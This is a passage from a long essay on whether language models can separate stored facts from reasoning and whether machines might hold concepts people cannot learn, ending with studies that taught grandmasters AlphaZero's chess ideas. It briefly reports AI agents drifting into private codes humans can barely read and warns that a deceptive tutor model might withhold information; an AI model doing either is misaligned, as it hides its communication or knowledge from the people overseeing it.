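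Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew more cautious conclusions from a larger study, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They evaluated 16 models on 24 benchmarks, sorted beforehand by whether each depends mostly on knowledge or on reasoning. For one model, they measured how many of the numbers in each layer were close to zero as it read the questions. In the lower layers, this count differed between benchmarks, but not significantly between the knowledge and reasoning groups. When they added the word "Answer:" to the end of every question, the benchmarks' order on this measure changed a great deal, which showed that much of the apparent difference had come from how the questions ended.

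Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's internal state before the model answered. For two factual benchmarks, the classifier improved steadily through the middle and later layers. For a logic and a mathematics benchmark, it stayed close to chance in two of three models and did only somewhat better in the third. These results fit the idea that a model can retrieve a fact in one pass but must work out a sum over several steps. They fit less well with the idea that knowledge is stored in the lower layers, although a model might store a fact in a lower layer and match it to an answer option in a higher one.

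Like Yang and colleagues, the study found that knowledge scores rise more steadily with size than reasoning scores do. Wang and colleagues point out that the larger models also differ in their design and training data, so size may not be the cause. They found another problem with multiple-choice tests. Accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced the correct option on a science test with "none of the above", so the models had depended on seeing the right answer. Both studies show where activity differs between tasks, but neither disabled layers to see which ability would suffer, which would be stronger evidence.

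### Facts that only reasoning brings out

Reasoning also improves a model's recall of facts, so the difference between its accuracy with and without reasoning does not measure reasoning ability alone. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can run with reasoning switched on or off. They used two sets of simple factual questions that do not need to be broken into steps, and measured how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. Reasoning helped every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled the success rate. A model given many attempts could guess an answer such as a year by chance, but reasoning also improved accuracy on a single attempt.

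Part of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less. On the first set, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then began to fall.

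The rest came from recalling related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the researchers switched reasoning off again but supplied the list without its tenth entry, Gemini still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across many questions, such lists helped considerably more than filler.

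On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which could explain some of the difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

These results seem to conflict with the small losses that Yang and colleagues found in history and political science. Multiple-choice questions may explain part of the difference, because a model needs only to recognize the right answer among those listed. Training probably explains some of it too, since QwQ gained 4.1 points in history. In either case, the gain from thinking includes better recall, so it doesn't measure reasoning alone. A cognitive core without facts would also lose the kind of reasoning in which one fact leads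 to another.

### Learning to reason from worked examples

A model's recall depends on its reasoning, which in turn depends on what the model has read. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. Many of them showed how to do that type of calculation, in formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence answers to other questions of the same type.

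Goedecke is therefore right that models learn to reason from worked examples, but they may not need to retain those examples afterwards. A person can forget every exercise in a textbook and still solve equations. The finding also casts doubt on Karpathy's description of the two products of pretraining as unrelated. A worked solution to a physics problem can teach both the value of a constant and a method of calculation, so developers cannot leave out the texts that contain facts without also losing examples of reasoning.

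### A memory for common phrases

Engineers can build a separate place for facts into a model from the start, instead of deleting facts from a finished one. The Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University have done this with a component called Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). They argue that ordinary models waste several early layers on recognizing familiar names and set phrases, which a simple table could look up.

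Engram uses the last few tokens of the text, such as the pieces of "Max Planck", to look up a stored list of numbers. A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own entry, so a fixed formula assigns many combinations to each entry. Engram uses several such formulas, so two phrases that share an entry under one formula will rarely share entries under all of them. The model then multiplies the retrieved numbers by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on how well they suit the context. This value should be low for "Planck" in a sentence about the Planck space telescope.

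The rest of the model is a mixture of experts, a design with many small sub-networks of which only a few process any given token. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the amount of computation fixed, and varied how they divided the spare parameters between experts and memory. In the larger of two sets of trials, with models of about 10 billion parameters, the average penalty fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 when memory took about a fifth of the spare parameters. This means that the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 1.4%. The benefit was gone at about three-fifths. They conclude that memory cannot replace computation.

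They then trained a model of 27 billion parameters with Engram and compared it with one of the same size without it.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | +3.4 |
| CMMLU | Knowledge of many subjects, in Chinese | +4.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | +5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Difficult school science | +3.7 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | +3.0 |
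| MATH | Competition mathematics | +2.4 |
| Multi-Query NIAH | Finding several items in a long text | +12.8 |

Adding a memory table improved both knowledge and reasoning, and the largest gain was in reasoning, although such a table would be expected to help with knowledge. Cheng and colleagues explain this by showing that the early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. The table can also be stored in cheaper memory outside the main processor, where a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%.

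The result supports Karpathy's suspicion that storing knowledge in the same layers as reasoning has a drawback. But Engram did not remove any knowledge, and the model with it scored higher on knowledge than the one without it. The table is also not a separate encyclopedia that one could detach or replace. The model finds entries by exact wording, so the table suits names and fixed expressions better than facts that people can ask about in many ways. The entries were also trained together with the rest of the network, which could still store facts itself.

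### Erasing fifteen facts

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, attempted a similar separation through training alone. They took a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters and chose 15 facts about which country a city is in. They attached a classifier to layer 20 to identify each fact from the model's internal state, and adjusted the model to make the classifier fail. They also penalized the model for giving the right country unaided and rewarded it for doing so when the prompt contained the fact. Another penalty kept its general behaviour close to the original model's.

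The model had recalled all 15 facts but now recalled none, though it still answered correctly whenever the prompt supplied them. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing among 15 possibilities. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the facts may survive elsewhere in the model or in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

Peng and colleagues also suggest that forgetting improved the model's reasoning. Their evidence is two word problems on which the altered model wrote out its work under headings such as "Step 1". The original model also solved both, in fewer words. They report no accuracy score for mathematics, and they concede that the penalty on general behaviour might explain the longer answers.

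Peng and colleagues' theoretical argument is more useful. Training on facts and training on reasoning each push the model's parameters in a direction. If the two directions are at right angles, a small step that erases facts leaves reasoning almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues compared the directions for recalling facts and for reading an answer from a supplied text. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.11, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. A small step along the recall direction therefore affects reading about a ninth as much as an equal step along the reading direction. They did not measure the angle for mathematics, and erasing a large share of a model's knowledge would take many steps, whose side effects could add up.

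### Trivia and concepts

According to Peng and colleagues, their altered model could no longer distinguish individual cities but still treated each one as a city. If so, it lost facts and kept the concept that organizes them. Another plot in the same paper makes this less certain, because it shows the model's representations of cities mixed with those of fruits. This suggests the model may have lost part of the concept too.

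A cognitive core would have to distinguish facts it can look up from concepts it needs for reasoning. A model can explain the light in a hot oven just as well without storing Max Planck's date of birth, 23 April 1858. It also doesn't need to store the value of Planck's constant, because it can look the number up. But it does need the concept of energy, because the explanation depends on how much energy each mode of light holds. A model without that concept could not work out what to search for, and even if it found the right page, the page would explain quanta in terms of energy. Much like Archimedes, the model would need a course of lessons before it could use the page.

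Trivia and concepts differ in degree. Energy connects to thousands of other ideas, Planck's birthday connects to almost none, and the concept of a quantum lies somewhere in between. Curvature might track part of this difference, since components that the model uses for many texts tend to survive the edit. But frequency is an imperfect guide to how much depends on a concept. Celebrity names appear on far more web pages than the quantum does, even though physics doesn't depend on them.

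Karpathy's proposal is compatible with this, because the core he describes would keep its algorithms and problem-solving strategies. People have to learn most of these, so his system would have less of a particular kind of knowledge. Existing experiments are still far from producing even that.

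## Arguments about concepts that people could not pass to one another

Archimedes could have learned the concept of energy from a course of lessons, and British teenagers learned part of quantum theory in eight weeks. These cases suggest that anyone willing to study can eventually learn any concept that somebody else has. Several philosophers deny this, and some AI researchers now worry that machines will develop concepts that people cannot learn. But attempts to teach a concept can fail for several reasons, some of which are easy to fix.

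### Four reasons for failure

Sometimes people lack only the word for a concept. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers call both "blue". English speakers can still see the difference and could learn the two words in a minute. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that having a word for something is different from being able to represent it.

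A learner may also lack earlier concepts on which the new one depends. This is the main obstacle to explaining quantum physics to Newton. He would not understand a teacher who began with equipartition or the energy of a mode, but she could start with calculus and vibrating strings, which he knew, and work up through heat, energy and probability. This might take a year or more, but students now learn all of it, and we have no reason to think that Newton couldn't.

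Other ideas are too large to hold in mind. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer checked. A mathematician can follow the strategy and any single case, but nobody takes in the whole proof at once. A concept of that size would be even harder to teach if its parts made sense only together, because a teacher could not divide it into cases.

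Finally, there may be concepts that no human mind can form, even with the best teacher and unlimited time and paper. Definitions and teaching can supply missing words and background, so the only concepts people could never pass to one another are those that are too large or that human minds cannot form. These four obstacles can look the same from outside. A physicist who does not understand a machine's explanation might lack a term, a prerequisite, enough memory, or the kind of mind the explanation requires.

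### Knowledge that people have but cannot state

People already use a lot of knowledge they can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognize a friend's face among thousands but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Polanyi's best-known example is the bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and knowing it does not keep a beginner upright.

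The same is true of some laboratory work. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using written instructions alone. The successful laboratories had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though these people often could not say which detail of their design mattered.

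Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, but people pass it on by demonstration and practice, so it is a poor example of an incommunicable concept. If a machine uses a regularity that it can't explain, its knowledge may be tacit, like a cyclist's, and people might still acquire it by practising with the machine.

### The case for limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. McGinn believes that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He thinks that this property is natural and that another kind of mind might easily understand it.

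McGinn considers how people could reach the concept. Looking inward reveals our experiences but not the brain, and observing the brain reveals only cells and electrical signals. Physicists inferred atoms from what they observed, but McGinn holds that we could not infer the missing property this way, because explaining observations of the brain only ever leads to more concepts of the same physical type.

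The history of quantum physics casts some doubt on this last step. Nobody has perceived an amplitude, and physicists arrived at the concept by trying to explain spectral lines and other ordinary measurements. McGinn could reply that they were extending an idea they had learned from water waves, which can also cancel. That seems fair for the early stages, but if analogy and mathematics can extend a familiar idea that far, it is hard to say in advance what their limit is.

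Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued for more general limits in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). *Human intelligence* (Boudry, 2019) reports his claim that there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor called this epistemic boundedness. In his view, every mind has built-in structure, which is likely to restrict what it can believe. The no-free-lunch theorems support the claim that every mind has built-in structure, since a learner with no built-in assumptions would never do better than chance on new cases.

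The second half depends on whether the built-in structure only biases a learner against some ideas or makes the learner unable to represent them. Suppose a learner gives an idea odds of one in a million, then makes a series of observations that are each twice as likely if the idea is true. After 20 observations the odds are about even, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so a strong bias only delays the learner. But a learner who cannot represent the idea gives it no probability, and no amount of evidence will change that. Fodor's argument requires this stronger kind of limit. People's innate expectations about solid objects seem to have been only a bias, because physicists overcame them.

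Many writers find the comparison with other animals more persuasive than either argument. Dogs will never understand prime numbers, and human brains evolved the same way theirs did. Boudry reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker is sympathetic to this argument, since our ancestors did not have to understand the cosmos to have children. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) extends the point to all intelligent systems, arguing that each finds some tasks easy and others almost impossible. People, for example, have a very small working memory and do arithmetic slowly.

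Daniel Dennett objected that a dog cannot even understand the question whether there is a largest prime, while people can ask what produces consciousness, discuss the question and improve it. Uriah Kriegel argued similarly that anyone who understands a problem must also be able to understand what would count as its solution. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against Kriegel, so philosophers have not settled the matter.

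Mathematics provides some evidence for each side. Schoolchildren can understand the statement of Fermat's last theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote down around 1637. Andrew Wiles proved it only in the 1990s, using concepts that nobody had in Fermat's time. People can therefore understand a question without having the concepts needed to answer it. But mathematicians eventually formed those concepts and taught them to each other. Dennett's objection also does not apply to concepts so foreign that we could not even ask the questions they would answer.

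### The claim that people can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch defends the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, who can understand anything that any other being could explain. He argues that if a machine or an alien is ahead of us only in speed and memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. He compares belief in a different kind of advantage, one that such tools could not give us, to belief in the supernatural.

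His model for this is universality in computing. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine, given the right program and enough time and storage, can carry out any calculation that any other such machine can. As far as physicists know, computers can simulate brains and other physical systems to any desired accuracy. A person with enough pencils and paper can follow any program by hand, and so could in principle reproduce every step of an alien's thinking.

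A person could carry out every step of a model's computation without understanding the result. GPT-1900, the small vintage model, has 3.3 billion parameters and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 6.6 billion in total, to produce one token. Someone who completed one operation every five seconds would need about a thousand years per token, and would then have a fragment of a sentence about the ether without knowing why the model produced it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese.

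Universality in Turing's sense is also very common. One universal system is a row of black and white cells with an eight-entry rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Nobody supposes that the row of cells could understand quantum physics, so if people can understand everything, it must be for some reason other than universality in this sense.

Deutsch's other reason is his view that people understand things by creatively guessing explanations and criticizing them, and that nothing limits where this process can lead. That is plausible for science so far, but it is a claim about human creativity that Turing's theorem does not prove. The comparison with the supernatural does not help much either. Something that an alien can explain to other aliens is explicable and natural, but people still might not be able to follow the explanation.

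### Finite lives and borrowed memory

Unlike people, Turing's machine has unlimited storage and time. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. If the shortest adequate explanation of a concept were longer than that, nobody could read it in a lifetime, even if every sentence were easy.

Long explanations usually become manageable because they contain patterns. A chess master remembers a castled king as one unit, and a physicist writes the rule for combining amplitudes in a single line. An explanation without patterns cannot be shortened in this way. Suppose a material's behaviour depends on 30 features, each present or absent, and every combination gives a different result for no general reason. A full account would be a list of 2³⁰ entries, just over a billion, which would take 34 years to read at one entry per second without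 a break.

Such a list is hardly a concept, since whoever has it has only memorized it. A regularity between the list and the one-line rule might have a real structure, with 100,000 parts that all affect each other. A neural network with billions of parameters could store it, but a person would forget the first parts before reaching the last. This would limit what people can understand in practice, even if Deutsch is right that they lack only memory and speed.

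Boudry, a philosopher, answers that people have never relied on their brains alone. We can't see ultraviolet light, but we build instruments that turn it into something visible. No scientist can picture the whole climate system, so groups of scientists build mathematical models and run them on computers. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, calls such computing "externalized deductions", which short-term memory does not limit. Boudry adds that people rely on each other's thinking, and that science depends on this more than anything else.

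He imagines alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that its naked apes would never learn about bacteria or curved space. The visitors would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since then. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019) argue in *The end of science* that people can keep combining tools in new ways, so nobody can list all the combinations. They conclude that pessimists should have to show that no possible combination could bring people closer to solving a supposed mystery.

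This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to know that a particular problem is beyond us. It is less helpful on whether people could pass a concept to one another, because a group can use knowledge that none of its members has. A thousand specialists and their computers can predict the climate well together, but there may be no concept of the whole that one specialist could teach another. The standard of proof is also unreasonably high if any tool counts, because a machine that already has the concept would be a tool. People who simply asked it for answers would then have "extended" their minds to include the concept without learning anything.

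Boudry also points out that the limit might come gradually, with each advance taking more effort than the last. In that case no concept would be strictly impossible to pass on, but some would take more years of study than anyone has.

### Correct theories that nobody finds intuitive

People can have a correct theory and still be unable to make sense of it. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses this with being unable to find the theory at all. They contend that his arguments show only that a solution to the mind–body problem would be hard to grasp. We might still be able to write it down and test it.

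People can teach quantum mechanics to one another even if all of them still find it strange. Boudry quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics", although its predictions are extremely accurate. Feynman may well have been right if understanding requires a comfortable mental picture. But he taught the subject for decades, and his students could explain interference and work out new cases, so quantum mechanics does not show that some concepts cannot pass between people.

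### Alien concepts

Whether machines have concepts that people cannot learn matters a great deal for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the problem using sets. Let C_M be the set of concepts that a machine can understand and C_H the set that people can understand. The machine's concepts that people do not natively understand are

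C_M \ C_H

where the backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second". Some of these concepts are merely unfamiliar, and people could learn them with effort, a good translation or a better explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts. These are concepts that play a causal part in the machine's computation but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

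In 1899 nobody had the concept of the energy quantum, but it was never alien in this sense, because people could learn it. The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "effectively", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave vague. Few concepts are alien if a translation may be a billion words long, but many may be if it has to fit into a university course. "Untranslatable" is a weaker condition than "unlearnable", as Kuhn's point about bilingual people shows.

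Ayonrinde and Jaburi then state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. According to its strong form, people can understand everything important about how an intelligence behaves if it belongs to a suitable class. According to its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. In trying to understand it, people may use notes, tools and as much time as they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to Deutsch's view, but they acknowledge that they offer no argument for it, and they leave it to others to define the class of intelligences it covers.

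They argue that interpretability can't succeed without at least the weak form. This gives researchers a reason to hope the weak form is true, but no evidence that it is. The weak form might also be less reassuring than it seems. Suppose people can explain 98% of a weather model's forecasts in familiar terms, but the other 2% are its forecasts of the worst storms. They would then be unable to explain the forecasts they most need to check.

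### Giving instructions across the gap

People would have trouble instructing an AI whose concepts were alien to them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI would obey us, then asks whether we could give it sensible instructions when many of its options would fit our concepts badly or not at all.

He approaches this through invented memoirs by people who serve ants. In one, people do only what ants already understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study disease, so they cannot help when an infection destroys the colonies. In another, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them near the colony. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards.

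The obvious precautions also fail. People who may only give the ants information can tell them where food is but cannot explain infection. People who may take only actions the ants recognize can lead an infected ant away but cannot use an antifungal drug. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, including whether they would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts this question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

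The memoirs show what would go wrong if the gap were that wide, but not that it will be. Unlike ants, people have language and can ask what an antifungal is. Conitzer considers whether people could follow a superintelligent system with enough effort and help, and says he does not see how anyone could be confident that they could. One of his reasons is that physicists have made little progress towards an intuitive grasp of quantum physics in a century. Like Feynman's remark, this is better evidence about intuition than about teaching. A person who lacks an intuitive grasp of entanglement can still decide whether to pay for a quantum computer.

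### Looking for concepts without names

*Xeno-Interpretability*, published in September 2026, proposes a way to search for alien concepts in language models. Pierucci and colleagues write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They call the remaining distinctions, X = M \ H, xeno-representations.

The first argument is about counting. The internal state of a network is a long list of numbers, and any set of possible states defines a property, such as "the model is representing Paris". If each number can take infinitely many values, there are more properties than finite descriptions, so most properties have no description in any language. Real networks have only finitely many states, but their properties still greatly outnumber the short descriptions. For example, a toy network of ten switches has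 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. Fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ of these, a tiny share, can have a description of 500 bits or less.

The same argument applies to sets of whole numbers. Nobody can describe most of them, yet mathematicians can still communicate. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that no model uses. Any distinction a model does use has a finite description, because the model itself has one. GPT-1900, for example, fits into 6.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. So the counting argument cannot show that alien concepts exist. The useful question is whether a given distinction has a description short enough for a person to learn.

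Their practical proposal is to separate finding a representation from interpreting it. Researchers would look for an internal pattern with three features:

- it recurs reliably in many contexts;
- changing it has specific effects on what the model does, beyond those of an equally large random change;
- attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers, although the pattern itself stays the same.

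Pierucci and colleagues report no such pattern, and all their examples are hypothetical. In the simplest, strengthening a pattern makes distant words in a text more likely to share a letter, which would be odd but which anyone could understand. In a stranger case, a model has a stable state halfway between its representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and this state affects its output in consistent ways that no human concept summarizes.

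Pierucci and colleagues suspect that researchers who look inside models keep finding familiar concepts, such as sentiment and refusal, partly because many of their methods start from a human label and search for a matching pattern. Another possible reason is that models trained on human writing mostly have human concepts. The criticism of the methods is fair, but it only removes some evidence against alien concepts and adds none for them. Pierucci and colleagues also accept that a pattern that nobody can interpret now may turn out to have an ordinary meaning once somebody finds better examples of it.

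### Mathematics that machines might share

Physics has often advanced through new mathematics, which is a natural place to expect concepts that people would struggle to follow. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility, which they call provocative, that AI systems might make discoveries using new types of mathematics that they could communicate to each other but not explain to people. Trying to make people understand might then only slow progress.

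Shalyt and colleagues raise this as a caveat to their main argument, which is that AI systems should produce explicit theories that people can test, because a system that only predicts is hard to correct. They also cite a related effect, in which AI agents trained to cooperate drift from ordinary language towards codes of their own. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which such agents did their task almost perfectly using messages that people could barely interpret.

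Agents that use a private code do not necessarily have alien concepts. Two agents might use a meaningless string for "red circle on the left", and anyone who broke the code could learn what it meant. Mathematics would be beyond people only if they still could not understand it after its notation had been completely translated.

A program can check that a proof is correct even if nobody understands why it works. According to Pierucci and colleagues, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. About ten thousand AI agents had worked on it together. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently settled", though its formal evaluation was continuing. If mathematicians don't yet understand the proof, that may be because they have had only a few weeks with it, and difficult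 proofs by people have sometimes taken years to absorb.

### Evidence without an example

Nobody can give an example of a concept that people cannot have, because describing it well enough would mean having it. Conitzer uses ants as his example for this reason. Boudry accepts that there may be things we will never be able to ask about, but calls it arrogant to assume that they exist, because nothing can be said about them.

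Philosophers distinguish beliefs *de dicto*, which are about whoever or whatever fits a description, from beliefs *de re*, which are about a particular person or thing. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, explains the difference with the tallest man in the world. Someone can believe *de dicto*, on general grounds, that the tallest man is over eight feet tall without having met him or knowing who he is. In the same way, we could have good general grounds for believing that some concepts are beyond people without being able to think about any one of them. Boudry is right that we could not say what such a concept contains, but we could say something about where it occurs and what it does.

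A trend in the concepts that people can learn could be one general reason to think that they cannot learn others. Suppose that researchers taught people regularities with more and more interacting parts, and that each extra part doubled the time needed. If ten parts took one week, 25 parts would take 2¹⁵ weeks, or about 630 years. The researchers could infer that people could not learn the 25-part regularity, even if nobody understood it. The inference would fail if someone found a better way to teach it, as the diagrams of qubits may be for part of quantum theory.

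Shalyt and colleagues suggest that people might recognize a discovery, even one they can't understand, by how much it compresses the data. If machines using a private notation could describe a large set of measurements in far less space than our best theory needs, and predict new measurements better, they would presumably have found a real regularity. That would be good evidence that the machines had a concept of their own, but not that people could never learn it.

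A stronger test would give the system's best written explanation of the concept to both trained physicists and a second AI system that had not learned it. If the second system then solved new problems and the physicists did not, the explanation was probably adequate. Researchers could then give the physicists more time, better notes and software to keep track of details. If their scores rose slowly, the concept would seem too large to learn quickly. If their scores were still no better than guessing after years of varied teaching, it would become more plausible that people could not form the concept at all.

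Even then, the second system might have succeeded because it shared background knowledge with the first that the physicists could still acquire. Repeated failures can make it more likely that people cannot pass the concept to one another, but they never prove it, whereas one physicist who learns the concept and teaches it to a colleague shows that people can. Researchers have begun to look for such successes in chess by trying to teach grandmasters concepts they extracted from AlphaZero.

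## Experiments in teaching people what machines have found

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game of chess, but in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network represented many concepts that chess players already use. Finding a new concept in the program therefore requires separating it from the familiar ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) attempted this, then tried to teach what they found to four grandmasters who had all won world titles.

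When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the two layers the study used. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, a set of weights that gives these numbers a higher weighted sum when the concept is present. To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had examined and rejected. They looked for weights that score the chosen line at least as high as the others at each step, and took the set with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero.

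Suppose each position had only three numbers, and the preferred line led to (5, 2, 1) and a rejected one to (3, 2, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so the first number alone could explain why AlphaZero preferred its line. Some plans work by preventing something, so the researchers also searched for weights that give the preferred line the lower score.

This procedure yields a great many directions, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

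- They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% in a match between them. Disagreements therefore point to things the program learned late in training.
- They tested whether each concept was teachable to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions showing the concept. After training on some of these positions, it had to do better on others.
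- They tested novelty by finding the main patterns in the network's activity during AlphaZero's games and during grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately.

Choosing students in this way removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 in every thousand. Because the novelty test only compares games, an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get the chance to play could still pass as new.

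Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
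| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This leaves White with the better position, but it would lose the game if the pawn were still on its old square. Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised them. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

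All four players improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is modest. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more rises would occur about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for whole-number gains with that average and that many rises and falls.

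The study also had no control group. When the researchers taught networks, they compared concept lessons with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they didn't do this with people. So the grandmasters might have improved just because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong look for strange moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

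### What the teachability filter removed

The filter removes concepts that are hard to teach, which probably include any that are beyond people. Suppose AlphaZero relied on a regularity with 100,000 interacting parts. A student network would be unlikely to learn it from a small set of positions, so the researchers would have discarded it before any grandmaster saw it. They might not have found it at all, since their search favoured directions that use few numbers. The eight improvements out of 13 are therefore very weak evidence about what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

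Most of the discarded candidates were probably not profound. Many may have been familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. But the filter discards concepts that are too difficult along with those that are useless, because the student fails to improve in both cases.

Passing the filter also does not guarantee that people can learn a concept. The student networks had the same design as their teacher, and the earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), warns that teaching a network may differ from teaching a person. It also reports that one grandmaster failed to learn a concept, though with only four puzzles per concept, this could have happened by chance.

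The study also did not test whether people could pass the concepts to one another, and it is unclear how a grandmaster would have explained them. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as, roughly, manoeuvres that span the whole board, and they concede that it may not be obvious what the examples of another have in common. If the players did learn something, their knowledge may be tacit, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. The natural next step would be to ask a player who improved to teach another grandmaster, and then test the second one on new puzzles.

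The lessons could be improved by adapting them to each player. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge could tutor players by working out what each one already understands, choosing puzzles just beyond that, and answering questions. The paper calls this agentic interpretability, but its examples are hypothetical and it reports no trial. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be hard to evaluate, because every learner's answers would change the lesson. They also warn that it relies on a cooperative model, since a deceptive tutor might leave out important information.

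### Explanations that help and explanations that do harm

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard that the chess study does not fully meet. He called a learning program weak if its predictions improve with more data, and strong if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong program must also teach its findings to people, who must then do better than people who studied only the same data.

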